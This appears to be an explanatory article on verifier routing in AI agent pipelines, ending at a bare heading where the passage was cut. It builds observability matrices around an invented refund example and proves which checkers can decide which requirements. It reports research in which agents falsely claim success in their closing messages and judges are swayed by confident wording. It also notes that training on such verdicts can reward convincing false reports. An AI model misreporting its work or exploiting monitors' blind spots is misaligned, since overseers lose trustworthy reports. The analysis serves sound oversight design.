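# Routing each requirement to a verifier that can observe it

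## What goes wrong when a check goes to an agent that cannot see the evidence?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit files, query databases, run commands and send messages, choosing each step based on the last result. Developers often join several agents into a pipeline, where one plans the task, another does the work, and another checks the result against a list of conditions before anybody relies on it. The checker may also be an ordinary program, such as a test script. Verifier routing means deciding which checker gets which condition. This matters because a checker can tell whether a condition holds only if it would see something different when the condition fails.

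Anthropic described a pipeline of this sort in March 2026. A planner turned a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification, and a generator built the application feature by feature. An evaluator then opened the running program in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and tested its buttons and database. One stage of the build had 27 criteria. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied the checking of investment-banking work, where a single task had between 67 and 128 criteria. It is tempting to give a list that long to one reviewer, and the easiest thing to paste into the reviewer's prompt is the agent's closing message.

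### Requirements, traces, final states and probes

A requirement is one condition that the finished work must meet, with its own verdict of met or unmet. A verifier is the agent, model or program that returns the verdict. An evidence source is anything the verifier can read or run to reach the verdict.

Two common sources of evidence are the trace and the final state. The trace is the recorded sequence of the working agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The final state is the files, databases and other stored data as that agent left them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, distinguishes them using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A verifier can check this with a probe, a read-only query to the environment such as a database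 lookup.

A verifier that sees only the trace can be misled by incorrect tool results. In principle, a complete trace determines the final state, which *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines as the environment after the agent's recorded actions have run on the initial state. But a tool result is only a report, and *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) includes test cases in which a tool reports a value that is missing from the stored data. A verifier that sees only the final state can miss a lookup, which changes nothing in a database, or a late confirmation, which can leave the same records as one that arrives in time.

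### An invented refund

The following case is invented. An online shop's agent must refund $120 on order 81 after the customer confirms. It must also update the shop's refund spreadsheet and tell the customer what it did. The work has six requirements:

- **R1:** the refund is in the database.
- **R2:** the customer confirmed first.
- **R3:** the refunded amount equals the amount the order lookup returned.
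- **R4:** the updated spreadsheet recalculates without errors.
- **R5:** the reply states the amount.
- **R6:** the customer's bank received the money.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent handling a refund must get confirmation beforehand and report afterwards, and that these duties come from company policy rather than the text of the task. The sample refund task in Anthropic's guide combines a check for a processed refund in the stored data, a check for identity verification among the tool calls, and a model that grades the tone.

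### What four kinds of verifier see

A *reply reader* gets the customer's request, the requirement and the agent's final message. It can settle R5 by checking whether the message contains the amount.

A *log reader* gets the trace, so it can see whether the customer's confirmation or the refund call came first, which is all that checking R2 requires. Checking R3 requires the figure that the order lookup returned, which is also in the trace and perhaps nowhere else.

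A *database probe* reads what the database holds now instead of relying on the agent's account. That works for R1, but not for R2 unless the shop stores the time of each confirmation. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) opens with a real run that shows the danger. A telecom agent read that the contract on a phone line had ended, then restored the line anyway, which broke the rules. The benchmark still scored the run as a success because it checked only the final state. A verifier with perfect access to the final state can't check a rule about how the agent got there, so it can miss violations just as a reviewer who trusts what agents write can.

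An *executor* opens the delivered files in their own format and runs code on them. Dücker and colleagues' open-source verifier, Gandalf, works this way. It starts only after the working agent has finished, uses a temporary copy of the workspace under a separate user account, and has tools that cannot alter the original. R4 needs a verifier like this because a spreadsheet file can store a formula together with the value it last produced, so a text export may show 120 in a cell whose formula will fail at the next recalculation. Dücker and colleagues sorted the checks in their banking rubrics into nine types, six of which depended on properties, such as formula structure and layout, that are lost when a file is converted to text or an image.

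The same verifier can fill different roles in different setups, so you cannot infer from its name what evidence it sees. Autorubric, a tool that grades each requirement with a separate model call, was a log reader in the tests by Dücker and colleagues, where it read the full trace. In the main comparison by Sanayei and colleagues, it was a reply reader and saw only the request and the final reply. Some systems fill several roles at once. Sauron, the verifier that Sanayei and colleagues propose, searches the trace, queries the final state and can run code on a scratch copy of the files.

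None of the four can check R6. The shop's records can show that the shop sent the money, but not that it arrived, because the customer's bank keeps those records separately.

### One reviewer, six passes

Suppose now that the pipeline gives all six requirements to a single reply reader, and the agent's closing message is "Done, refunded".

The reviewer can find a reason to pass all six requirements. It can infer from "refunded" that the refund is in the database and the customer has the money. It can assume that the agent followed policy, and so asked the customer first and took the amount from the order, and that "done" covers the spreadsheet. It can even pass R5 by treating an announced refund as close enough to a stated amount. But the agent could have written the same two words after the refund tool returned an error, without asking the customer anything, and with the spreadsheet full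 of broken references. The pipeline would still record six passes, with nothing to mark five of them as guesses.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs from eight model families on the benchmark tau2-bench. One airline agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to the customer's card when the database had no record of it. In 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs, the agent's last message reported a success that had not happened. The share was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, though Advani warns that one such domain is too little to establish the cause. The models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the newest.

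*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) supports this with more recent evidence from real work. It annotated 435 reports that coding agents had delivered to developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. This is not a failure rate, since a report can overstate one point about otherwise sound work, but it does mean that a reviewer with only the report is relying on a document that may be wrong. In one case, an agent reported that its change ensured the database tables would exist. The agent had made the change, but the routine that the change relied on discarded every SQL command because each chunk of the file began with a comment. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors as before.

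### Why a better model in the same seat does not help

Using a more capable reviewer does not fix the problem for R1 to R4 or for R6.

Two runs of the refund task both end with the reply "Done, refunded". In run A the refund tool worked and the database holds a refund of $120. In run B the tool returned an error. A verifier that reads only the reply receives identical input from both runs, so it marks R1 unmet with the same probability *p* in each. Its chance of error is *p* on A and 1 − *p* on B, which add up to 1 whatever *p* is. If it always gives the same verdict on the same input, it is wrong about exactly one of the runs. A stricter prompt raises *p* and a more lenient one lowers it, but either change only moves errors from one run to the other.

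Nothing in this argument depends on how clever the reviewer is, and Huang proves the general form for any checker and any restricted view.

A reply can carry some information about the database, because agents that have failed may word their closing messages differently from agents that have succeeded. Advani found that a simple classifier trained on word frequencies in these messages separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one; 0.5 is guessing.) But when the classifier flagged the most suspicious tenth of runs, half the flags were false alarms. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, which changed the classifier's verdict in roughly 20 to 25% of cases. The classifier is good enough for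 choosing which runs a person should look at first, but it cannot establish that order 81 has its refund.

Measurements by Sanayei and colleagues fit this argument. They tested eight models as the reply reader, which cannot see the work itself. F1 on unmet requirements, where a perfect score is 1, stayed between 0.64 and 0.70, and the model they rate strongest scored 0.65. With that model, the reply reader wrongly rejected about four met requirements for every unmet one it wrongly passed.

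More documents do not help if the working agent wrote them. For example, the refund agent might fill in a field called "customer confirmed" in the order record. A database probe that reads the field would look like independent evidence for R2, but it would only return what the agent wrote. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) states that a check on something the agent asserted shows only that the agent agreed with itself. The paper therefore accepts only fields that the surrounding infrastructure can write and the agent cannot.

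### Misjudging evidence is a different error

Of the six passes, only R5 was a mistake about evidence the reviewer could see. The reviewer had the whole reply, which contains no amount. A more careful model or a clearer instruction would fix this mistake.

Verifiers make this kind of mistake too. Advani gave five judge models the full record of each run, including tool results, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. No combination of model and prompt got above an AUROC of 0.65, even when the prompt included the complete task specification. The judges gave weight to confident closing language rather than to the tool results. Those judges, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are old by the standards of late 2026, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a current model would make this mistake. In early runs, the evaluator in Anthropic's application-building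 pipeline also found real bugs, then decided that they did not matter much and approved the work. Several rounds of reading its logs and revising its prompt made it a reasonable grader.

Revising the prompt would not have shown a verifier that reads only the reply what was in the database. To tell whether a wrong verdict came from poor judgment or missing evidence, one can check whether the verifier's input contained the fact that would have corrected it. If it did, the verifier needs improving; otherwise, the requirement went to the wrong verifier, or the verifier needs another evidence source. Developers who see only the wrong verdict can easily work on the prompt when the fault lies in the routing.

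### From grading text to inspecting the work

Checking by reading made sense when the work was text. Language models took over much of the grading of summaries and chat answers because they could apply a written standard quickly and cheaply. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of judge as a function from the work and a fixed packet of context to a verdict. The judge cannot gather evidence beyond that packet, which is a problem with agents because much of what they do ends up in files and databases outside it. Some early multi-agent frameworks had even weaker checks. According to *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026), the check in CAMEL was a partner agent's agreement, while MetaGPT ran unit tests.

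*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) was a turning point. It used one agent to judge the work of others on 55 software tasks with 365 requirements. The judge could inspect the files the other agents had produced. It agreed with the consensus of three human experts about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the older method of using a language model as a judge. By 2026 the idea had reached commercial products. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its Managed Agents service, a separate grader fetches every web page that a research brief cites, searches each page for the quoted words, and checks that the quotation supports the claim.

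Giving a judge tools does not improve every verdict. You et al. found uneven gains on benchmarks based on which response people prefer, which is unsurprising when the text already contains most of the evidence. A judge with tools is also still limited to what those tools can reach. *Collective Counterfactual Planning* (2026) calls a verifier qualified for a requirement if its observations are always enough to determine whether the requirement is met, and a verifier qualified for one requirement may be useless for another.

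## When can a verifier decide a requirement at all?

Before any agent starts work, a designer can often find out whether a verifier can decide a requirement. The designer looks for two possible situations that the verifier cannot tell apart, only one of which meets the requirement.

### Situations that look alike

Huang states this exactly with an observation map. A situation, *z*, is everything relevant about a finished job, including the trace, the final state and outside facts such as what arrived in the customer's bank account. The observation map *q* takes *z* to the part that a given verifier observes. For the reply reader in the refund example, *q*(*z*) is the customer's request and the agent's closing message. For the database probe, *q*(*z*) is the current records.

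A requirement is a function *f* that assigns "met" or "unmet" to each situation *z*. The verifier's procedure is a function *h* whose only input is the observation *q*(*z*). The verifier is exact if *h*(*q*(*z*)) = *f*(*z*) in every possible situation. Huang proves that an exact *h* exists if and only if *f* has the same value in any two situations that produce the same observation.

To prove this, suppose an exact *h* exists, and take two situations with the same observation. *h* gets the same input for both, so it returns the same verdict. Because that verdict is right both times, *f* must have the same value in both situations. Conversely, if *f* never differs between situations with the same observation, then each observation goes with exactly one truth value, and *h* can return that value.

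It is therefore easier to show that a verifier is unqualified than that it is qualified. A single pair of situations can rule it out, such as the two refund runs that both ended with "Done, refunded". Showing that it is qualified requires an argument that covers every possible situation.

Such pairs are easy to overlook when a requirement says how to build something and the test checks only what the result does. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes one from an audit of command-line agent tasks. The task asked for a C program that processes old log files and then uses inotify, a Linux facility, to watch a folder for new ones. The verifier checked that a process named "archiver" was running, that the output files existed, and that the totals were right before and after a new file arrived. A script in another language, running under the same name, could pass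 all these checks. The verifier could decide whether the totals were right, but not whether the program was in C or used inotify.

The proposition shows that a correct procedure exists but, as Huang notes, not that anyone can compute it. For example, a program's source code and input determine whether the program will ever stop, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. A qualified verifier can still be wrong because the evidence is too hard to interpret.

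Whether a verifier can decide a requirement also depends on which situations count as possible. Suppose the shop's own software added the line "refund recorded" to a reply exactly when the database held the refund. The reply reader would then be qualified for R1, the requirement that the refund is in the database, because two runs with the same reply could no longer differ in whether the database held the refund. Assuming that the agent always reports honestly would have a similar effect in theory, but it would exclude the failures that the check is supposed to catch.

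Small changes in a requirement's wording matter for the same reason. In Huang's telecom study, the log is enough to determine whether an agent restored a phone line after a record showed that the contract had ended, but not whether it restored a line whose contract had actually ended, because the record might be wrong or out of date.

Whether a verifier can decide a requirement also depends on when it checks. Huang distinguishes between an assessor, who sees the log of the completed run, and a gate, a program that can block a tool call before it runs. In the refund example, a gate could decide R2 when the agent tries to make the refund, because the customer has either confirmed by then or not. It could not decide R5, which concerns the final reply, because two runs can be identical up to the refund and end with different replies.

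### A team with partial views

A pipeline usually has several verifiers, and none has to be qualified to check every requirement. *Collective Counterfactual Planning* works out what a team needs. Its main example is a building site, where the electrician, the plumber and the inspector each understand only part of the house.

In the model, the state of the job is a point *x* in a *d*-dimensional space. Each agent *i* can represent only the directions in a subspace *V*ᵢ, so it perceives only *P*ᵢ*x*, the orthogonal projection of *x* onto *V*ᵢ. (In a plane, an agent that perceives only the horizontal direction sees only the first coordinate.) A requirement *O*ₖ is the set of points that satisfy it, and the goal is to satisfy all the requirements at once. The paper treats *V*ᵢ as a limit on what an agent can understand, not on the signals that reach it, but the condition for a correct verdict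 is Huang's, with *P*ᵢ as the observation map.

The set *Q*ₖ contains the qualified verifiers for requirement *k*. Agent *i* belongs to it if, for all points *x* and *y* with *P*ᵢ*x* = *P*ᵢ*y*, either both points satisfy *O*ₖ or neither does. The team has a verification cover if no *Q*ₖ is empty. Whether a cover exists depends on the team and the requirements, not on how the work goes, so the paper's planning procedure checks for one first. If some requirement has no qualified verifier, the procedure stops before looking for a plan.

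A team with a cover can declare the job finished when, for every requirement, the current state *x* looks to some qualified verifier like a state that satisfies the requirement. In symbols, for every *k* there must be an *i* in *Q*ₖ with *P*ᵢ*x* in *P*ᵢ*O*ₖ. This rule never stops the team too early. If *P*ᵢ*x* lies in *P*ᵢ*O*ₖ, some state *y* that satisfies requirement *k* looks the same as *x* to verifier *i*, and because *i* is qualified, *x* must satisfy the requirement too. The rule also never rejects a finished job, since a state that satisfies every requirement passes every check. Without a cover, the team can never satisfy the rule, because at least one requirement has no qualified verifier.

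The paper's two-agent example illustrates the rule. The agents must move a point in the plane from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Agent 1 sees only the horizontal coordinate, so it is qualified to check the requirement that this coordinate equals 1. Agent 2 sees only the vertical coordinate, so it is qualified to check the requirement that this coordinate equals 0. Agent 1 can push the point along a line that rises at 20 degrees, and agent 2 can push it straight down.

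At the start, agent 2 sees a vertical coordinate of 0 and has nothing to do. Agent 1 sees a horizontal coordinate of 0 and pushes the point about 1.06 units along its line, to (1, 0.364). If agent 1 were the only reviewer, it would accept this result, because it can't distinguish (1, 0.364) from (1, 0). But the push also changed the vertical coordinate, so agent 2 pushes the point down by 0.364, to (1, 0). Both checks now pass, and the team may stop.

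Some directions may be invisible to every agent. The paper calls these the dark subspace. Theorem 1 shows that if a point *x* satisfies the requirement and *x* + *z* does not, where *z* is a nonzero vector in the dark subspace, then *Q*ₖ is empty and the team can never validly declare the job finished. This is because *z* is perpendicular to everything any agent can represent, so *P*ᵢ*z* = 0 for every agent. Each agent therefore sees *x* and *x* + *z* as the same point, although only one of them satisfies the requirement.

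If the example had a third coordinate that neither agent could see and that had to be 0, the agents might bring the point to (1, 0, 0) by luck, but neither could tell it from (1, 0, 5). R6 has this problem in the refund example because only the customer's bank records whether the money arrived. More effort or a better plan would not help, because the theorem applies to every sequence of moves, including those that happen to succeed.

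These results are theoretical, and the paper doesn't test them on real teams. Its code checks the arithmetic in the examples, and its charts illustrate the results on randomly generated artificial instances. The stopping rule also depends on the model's assumptions that agents inspect without error and report truthfully. Theorem 1 doesn't need those assumptions, because if honest verifiers that make no mistakes can't settle a requirement from what they see, less reliable ones with the same views can't either.

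### When the evidence is split between verifiers

Theorem 1 might suggest that a team that sees everything between its members has a qualified verifier for every requirement. That is false. Keep the two agents from the plane, so that agent 1 sees only *x*₁ and agent 2 sees only *x*₂, and require that *x*₁ equal *x*₂. Four points are enough to show the problem:

| Point | Agent 1 sees | Agent 2 sees | *x*₁ = *x*₂ |
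|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | met |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | unmet |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | unmet |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | met |

When agent 1 sees 0, the point may be (0, 0) or (0, 1), and the requirement holds at only one of them. Agent 2 has the same problem with (0, 0) and (1, 0). Neither agent is qualified, so *Q*ₖ is empty even though the dark subspace contains only zero.

Requiring both agents to pass the work does not solve this. To accept (0, 0), both agents must pass the work when they see 0. To accept (1, 1), both must pass it when they see 1. But then both agents pass everything, including (0, 1). Requiring at least one agent to pass the work does not solve it either. To reject (0, 1) and (1, 0), both agents would have to fail the work whatever they saw, and then they would also reject (0, 0).

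Giving one verifier both values works. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe the general case for networks of computers. They call a fact distributed knowledge in a group if someone who knew everything the members know would know it. They show that a group's distributed knowledge is the same as the knowledge of a single agent whose view combines all the members' views. Such an agent confuses two situations only if every member does.

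*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) gives an example with the same form as the table. Alice and Betty each have a daughter, and each girl is at either the playground or the library. A girl who is at the playground without the other must call her own mother. Suppose neither mother gets a call. Alice can then rule out that only her own daughter is at the playground, and Betty can rule out the same for hers. Neither mother alone can tell whether the girls are together, but if the mothers share what they know, they can conclude that the girls are in the same place.

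In the planning model, a verifier that receives every agent's view misses only differences that lie in the dark subspace. It is therefore qualified for a requirement exactly when the requirement does not depend on that subspace. Theorem 1 gives the exact limit for a team that pools its evidence, but a team whose members judge separately can fall well short of that limit.

R3 of the refund example, which requires the refunded amount to equal the amount the order lookup returned, needs pooling. The database probe can read the amount the shop actually refunded, and the log reader can find the amount the lookup returned. If the refund tool might record one amount and report another, neither verifier has both figures. Two separate verdicts won't settle R3, but one verifier can if it has both the trace and a way to query the database.

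Sanayei and colleagues give a similar example. An assistant had to update a report on a household's spending, and one requirement was that the saved total for Amazon match the account data the assistant had retrieved. The saved report gave $1,147, but the account data in the trace came to $1,832.48. Each figure looks reasonable on its own, so a verifier can detect the error only by comparing the two.

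Pooling works only if the combined evidence includes the relation the requirement is about. Suppose the shop's chat system stores the customer's confirmation and the database stores the refund, but neither stores a time. A verifier with both records can tell that both events happened, but not which came first, so it still can't settle R2.

Research on fault detection also shows that several monitors together can detect more than any one of them alone. A system with several monitoring sites is called codiagnosable if, for each failure, at least one site can detect it from its own observations. *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* notes that a system may be able to detect every failure even when no single local monitor can. According to *A unified method to decentralized state inference and fault diagnosis/prediction* (2020), verifying whether several observers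 can jointly settle a property is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can do it for every system. A designer with a short list of requirements can still check each one by hand, by asking whether two situations could produce the same records but differ on the requirement.

### When the evidence only makes failure more likely

Evidence often makes one answer more likely without settling it. To cover these cases, let *r*(*o*) be the probability that a verifier flags the work when it observes *o*. The verifier's detection rate is the average of *r*(*o*) over the observations that occur when the requirement is unmet, and its false-alarm rate is the average over those that occur when it is met:

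detection rate = Σ *r*(*o*) · P(*o* | unmet)

false-alarm rate = Σ *r*(*o*) · P(*o* | met)

If observations have the same distribution whether the work is faulty or sound, the sums for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are identical term by term. The two rates are therefore equal under any decision rule, including a randomized one. A verifier that flags 80% of faulty work will also flag 80% of sound work, and one that never flags sound work will never detect a fault.

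A verifier that passes every requirement can still look accurate. If 90% of the requirements in a test are met, it is right 90% of the time. That accuracy comes from the share of met requirements and doesn't measure whether the verifier can recognise an unmet one.

When the distributions differ, a verifier can beat chance without being qualified. Its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate is the sum over observations *o* of *r*(*o*) · [P(*o* | unmet) − P(*o* | met)], where *r*(*o*) is the probability that it flags *o*. The verifier maximises this difference by flagging exactly the observations that are more common when the requirement is unmet. The size of that maximum depends on how strongly what the verifier observes correlates with what it doesn't.

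Suppose a shop has 900 successful refunds and 100 failed ones, and the agent's closing message sounds hesitant after 45 of the successes and 50 of the failures. A verifier that reads only this message and flags every hesitant one catches 50% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the successes. This is much better than chance, even though the verifier has no access to the database.

The other 50 failures end with the same confident words as 855 successes. A reply reader can't tell these runs apart, so it flags the false reports at the same rate as true reports with the same wording. It therefore works best on agents whose replies reveal their failures.

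The correlation can also disappear when the agent changes. If a new version of the agent sounds confident after every failure but still sounds hesitant after 45 successes, the same rule will detect none of the failures and flag 5% of the successes, which is worse than flagging at random. Training can cause a change like this if it rewards the agent according to the reader's verdicts, because a convincing false report then gets the same reward as real work.

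Sanayei and colleagues found both effects. People judged about 30% of the requirements in their main test unmet, so a verifier that flagged everything would score an F1 of about 0.46, well below the reply reader's 0.65. Gandalf, which could inspect files and stored data but not the trace, reached 0.90 on requirements about the agent's process. Sanayei and colleagues explain that some of these processes leave evidence in the final state, and that a judge can sometimes infer others from the final reply.

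They then built a test with 637 pairs, each consisting of a faulty version and a sound version of a run. In some pairs, the faulty version differs only in the trace. For example, they deleted a successful tool call and its result but left the reply and the files unchanged. A verifier that can't see the trace then receives the same input for both versions. On the whole test, the reply reader gave the correct verdict on 51% of the faulty versions and the wrong verdict on 68% of the sound ones, so its score, the first rate minus the second, was −0.17.

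A blind verifier that always gave the same verdict would score zero on 12 of the 13 kinds of fault. In the remaining kind, the requirement is met in both versions, so a constant verdict scores either +1 or −1, which can move the overall average by at most 0.08. The reply reader's score is lower than a constant verdict could produce, which suggests that it did pick up differences in some pairs and often drew the wrong conclusion from them.

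A verifier called Archipelago shows more clearly how the result depends on what a verifier can observe. It reads the final reply and compares the files and stored data before and after the run, but it has no access to the trace. It scored 1.00 on faults in which a tool reported saving a value that was missing from the stored data, and 0.55 on faults in which the stored value contradicted the agent's report. Its average over all 13 kinds of fault was 0.08, so its average on the other 11 was slightly below zero.

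### Knowledge and diagnosis

The idea behind Huang's proposition is older than AI agents. Halpern and Moses relate their definition of knowledge to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 analysis of knowledge in terms of possible worlds. In their version, a processor in a network has a view at each moment of each possible run. It knows a fact if the fact holds at every moment, in every possible run, when it has the same view. They point out that this definition ignores computing power, so a processor can "know" something in this sense without having worked it out.

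They also compare different choices of view. A processor whose view is its complete history never forgets, while one whose view is only its current state can't tell apart two histories that lead to that state. A log reader resembles the first, at least for the events that the log records, and a database probe resembles the second.

Engineers reached a similar condition when they studied faults that no sensor reports directly. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) traces this work to research on discrete-event systems, which move from state to state through separate events. In diagnosis, the question is whether an observer who sees only some of the events will eventually know that a hidden fault has occurred.

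Bollig compares four small systems that send a regular signal, *p*, and may have a hidden error. In the first, every error soon leads to a different signal, *r*, so an observer who sees *r* knows that an error occurred. In the second, the signal stays the same after an error, so an observer can never detect it. In the third, *p* is missing at the moment of the error and then returns. An observer can notice the gap by tracking every step, but not by recording only the signals that arrive. In the fourth, *r* always follows an error eventually but can take arbitrarily long, so no fixed deadline is long enough to detect every error.

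Delays like these affect when to run a check. Suppose every failed bank transfer came back to the shop within ten days and appeared in its records. A database probe would then be qualified for R6 on the eleventh day but not on the first. If some failed transfers leave no trace in those records, waiting won't make the probe qualified.

*Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) calls two runs a "critical pair" if they look the same to the observer but only one has the fault. A single critical pair makes the whole system undiagnosable, even if a monitor could give the right answer in every other run. The paper therefore also defines diagnosability for individual points in individual runs.

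An unqualified verifier may still decide a requirement in some cases. The database probe is unqualified for R3 because it can't observe what the order lookup returned. But if the database contains no refund, there is no refunded amount to match, so the probe can correctly return "unmet".

Bollig's monitors handle this by returning one of three verdicts: "true" if the property holds in every run that fits the monitor's observations, "false" if it fails in every such run, and a question mark otherwise. Under this rule, a probe that finds a refund of $120 would return a question mark for R3, because the lookup may have returned $120 or some other amount.

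## How is a table of requirements against evidence sources drawn up?

Once a designer knows which verifiers can decide which requirements, they can record this in an observability matrix, with a row for each requirement, a column for each verifier, and a mark where the verifier is qualified. The verifiers marked in row *k* form the set *Q*ₖ in *Collective Counterfactual Planning*, and the team has a verification cover if every row has at least one mark.

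The practical way to fill in a cell is to try to rule the verifier out. The designer lists exactly what the verifier receives, then looks for two situations in which it would receive the same input but only one meets the requirement. One such pair is enough to rule the verifier out, so the designer writes it down and leaves the cell blank. If no such pair exists, the designer writes down why, along with anything the argument assumes about the surrounding software.

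### Kálmán's matrix and NASA's

This table is different from the observability matrix in control theory. Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability around 1960 for systems whose state *x* is a list of *n* numbers. At each step, a fixed matrix *A* turns *x* into *Ax*, and the sensors read *Cx*, where *C* is also fixed. Kálmán's matrix stacks *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹. The readings over *n* steps determine the whole state if the matrix's rank (the number of independent rows) is *n*. If the rank is lower, some different starting states give the same readings forever.

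The state of a car moving at constant speed along a straight road is its position and speed, and each step adds the speed to the position. A position sensor gives Kálmán's matrix the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have rank 2, so two position readings are enough to work out the speed. A speed sensor gives the row (0, 1) twice, which has rank 1, and no number of speed readings reveals where the car started. The speed sensor fails Kálmán's test but is still qualified for the requirement that the car stay below 30 km/h, because that depends only on speed. Kálmán's matrix tests whether one set of sensors determines the whole state, while the table for agents compares several verifiers and tests one yes-or-no fact per row.

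Systems engineering has a closer relative, the verification matrix, which lists a product's requirements and how engineers will check each one. NASA's *Product Verification*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, defines four methods:

- **Inspection** is looking at the product, or at drawings and records. An inspector can see whether a safety pin carries a red flag with the right words on it.
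- **Demonstration** shows the product in use, without detailed measurements. A pilot can sit in a cockpit mock-up and reach for every control.
- **Test** uses the product under controlled conditions to collect detailed data.
- **Analysis** predicts the result from models and calculations, usually because there is no finished product to examine yet.

NASA's *Requirements Verification Matrix*, an appendix to the same handbook, limits the table to "shall" statements and gives each one a unique identifier and a source document. Alexander (2011), in *Requirement Assurance*, describes a fuller spreadsheet adapted from NASA's Ares I-X test rocket project. Each row holds about a dozen items, including the method, the success criteria, the date of the check and the name of an expert who owns the requirement. After the check, the owner must approve a "closure artifact", the document that serves as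 proof, before a systems engineer approves the verification.

A NASA matrix records the decision about how to check each requirement. An observability matrix is drawn up before that decision and shows which options exist for each requirement, if any. NASA's categories also describe what the checker does, which is not enough to tell what the checker will see. A reply reader and a log reader both do "inspection", but only the log reader can find out whether the customer confirmed before the refund.

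NASA's handbook does recognise that observability can limit a check. It says engineers must verify some requirements on a single component because they can't once it is part of a larger assembly. R2 in the refund example is similar, since the trace shows the order of events but the finished records may not.

### The refund table

The refund example has four verifiers. The last column below adds a pooled verifier, which reads the trace and can also query the database.

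| Requirement | Reply reader | Log reader | Database probe | Executor | Log and database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: refund is in the database | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| R2: customer confirmed first | | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| R3: refund equals the looked-up amount | | | | | ✓ |
| R4: spreadsheet recalculates without errors | | | | ✓ | |
| R5: reply states the amount | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| R6: customer's bank received the money | | | | | |

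The log reader gets no mark for R1, because it cannot observe whether the refund is in the database. The trace may contain a refund call for $120 on order 81, followed by the result "success", but this shows only that the refund tool reported success. The tool might reply as soon as it has queued the request, and the queue might then drop it. The database might undo the change because a later step in the same transaction failed, or another program might cancel the refund a minute later. In each case the trace is identical to that of a run whose refund is in the database.

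A log reader can also mark R1 unmet when it has been met. If the connection times out just after the database saves the refund, the trace shows a failed call even though the refund exists. A pipeline that acted on the log reader's verdict might then pay the customer twice.

The designer could justify giving the log reader a mark for R1 by showing that the tool's result always matches what the database has permanently saved, and that nothing else can change the record before the check. Both conditions depend on the shop's software, so the designer should record them next to the mark. Otherwise, an engineer who later makes the refund tool reply early to speed it up will invalidate the table without knowing it.

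A trace might also show the agent reading the refund back from the database. This lookup is better evidence than the tool's own report, but some runs won't include one, and the record may change afterward. The database probe avoids both problems because the pipeline runs it on every job, at the time of the check.

The log reader's entry for R4 is blank for a different reason. The log can be the same whether or not the refund spreadsheet recalculates without errors. Suppose the agent adds a row and never opens the other sheets, and a cell elsewhere in the file refers to a sheet that somebody deleted last month. Recalculating the file produces an error, but the agent's messages, calls and results are the same as they would be if the other sheets were sound. The executor can detect the error because it recalculates the file.

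Marks can depend on a requirement's wording. The reply reader, the log reader and the pooled verifier all have a mark for R5 because "the amount" means the $120 in the task. If R5 said that the reply must state the amount the shop had actually refunded, only the pooled verifier could decide it, and the other two would lose their marks. The log reader's mark for R2 depends on what can happen outside the trace. If customers could also confirm by telephone, a trace without a confirmation would no longer show that none was given, and the mark would have to be removed.

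### Choosing the fewest verifiers

Each column that a pipeline uses needs its own setup and access permissions, so a designer may want as few as possible. R6 has to come out first, because no choice of verifiers covers an empty row. The task is then to choose the smallest group of columns that has at least one mark in every remaining row. Computer scientists call this the set cover problem. Here the columns cover these sets:

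- reply reader: {R5}
- log reader: {R2, R5}
- database probe: {R1}
- executor: {R4}
- log and database: {R1, R2, R3, R5}

Only the executor covers R4 and only the pooled verifier covers R3, so any solution must include both. Together they cover R1 to R5, so the minimum is two verifiers. The reply reader is unnecessary because the trace contains the reply.

This table was easy to solve because two rows had a single mark each. Set cover is NP-hard in general, and no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. That rarely matters for a pipeline with few verifiers, since twenty columns give about a million combinations and a computer can try them all.

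For larger tables, a simple shortcut is the greedy method, which repeatedly chooses the column that covers the most uncovered rows. It can choose more verifiers than necessary. Suppose verifier A covers requirements 1, 2 and 3, verifier B covers 4, 5 and 6, and verifier C covers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy method starts with C, which covers four, and then needs both A and B to cover 3 and 6, although A and B alone would cover all six. For *n* requirements, it never uses more than 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* times the minimum number of verifiers, which is about 5.4 times for the longest banking rubric, with 128 criteria.

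The minimum also depends on what counts as one verifier. Sauron, the verifier by Sanayei and colleagues, could cover R1 to R5 alone because it can reach all the evidence for them. Once a pipeline has a verifier like that, it is more useful to choose which evidence sources to connect. The refund table needs three: the trace, the database and a way to recalculate the spreadsheet. A designer can also weight each column by the resources it uses and look for the cover that uses the least, instead of the smallest cover. Either way, a minimal cover may leave a requirement with only one check, so no other check would catch the mistake if that verifier misreads its evidence.

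### Rows for a long rubric

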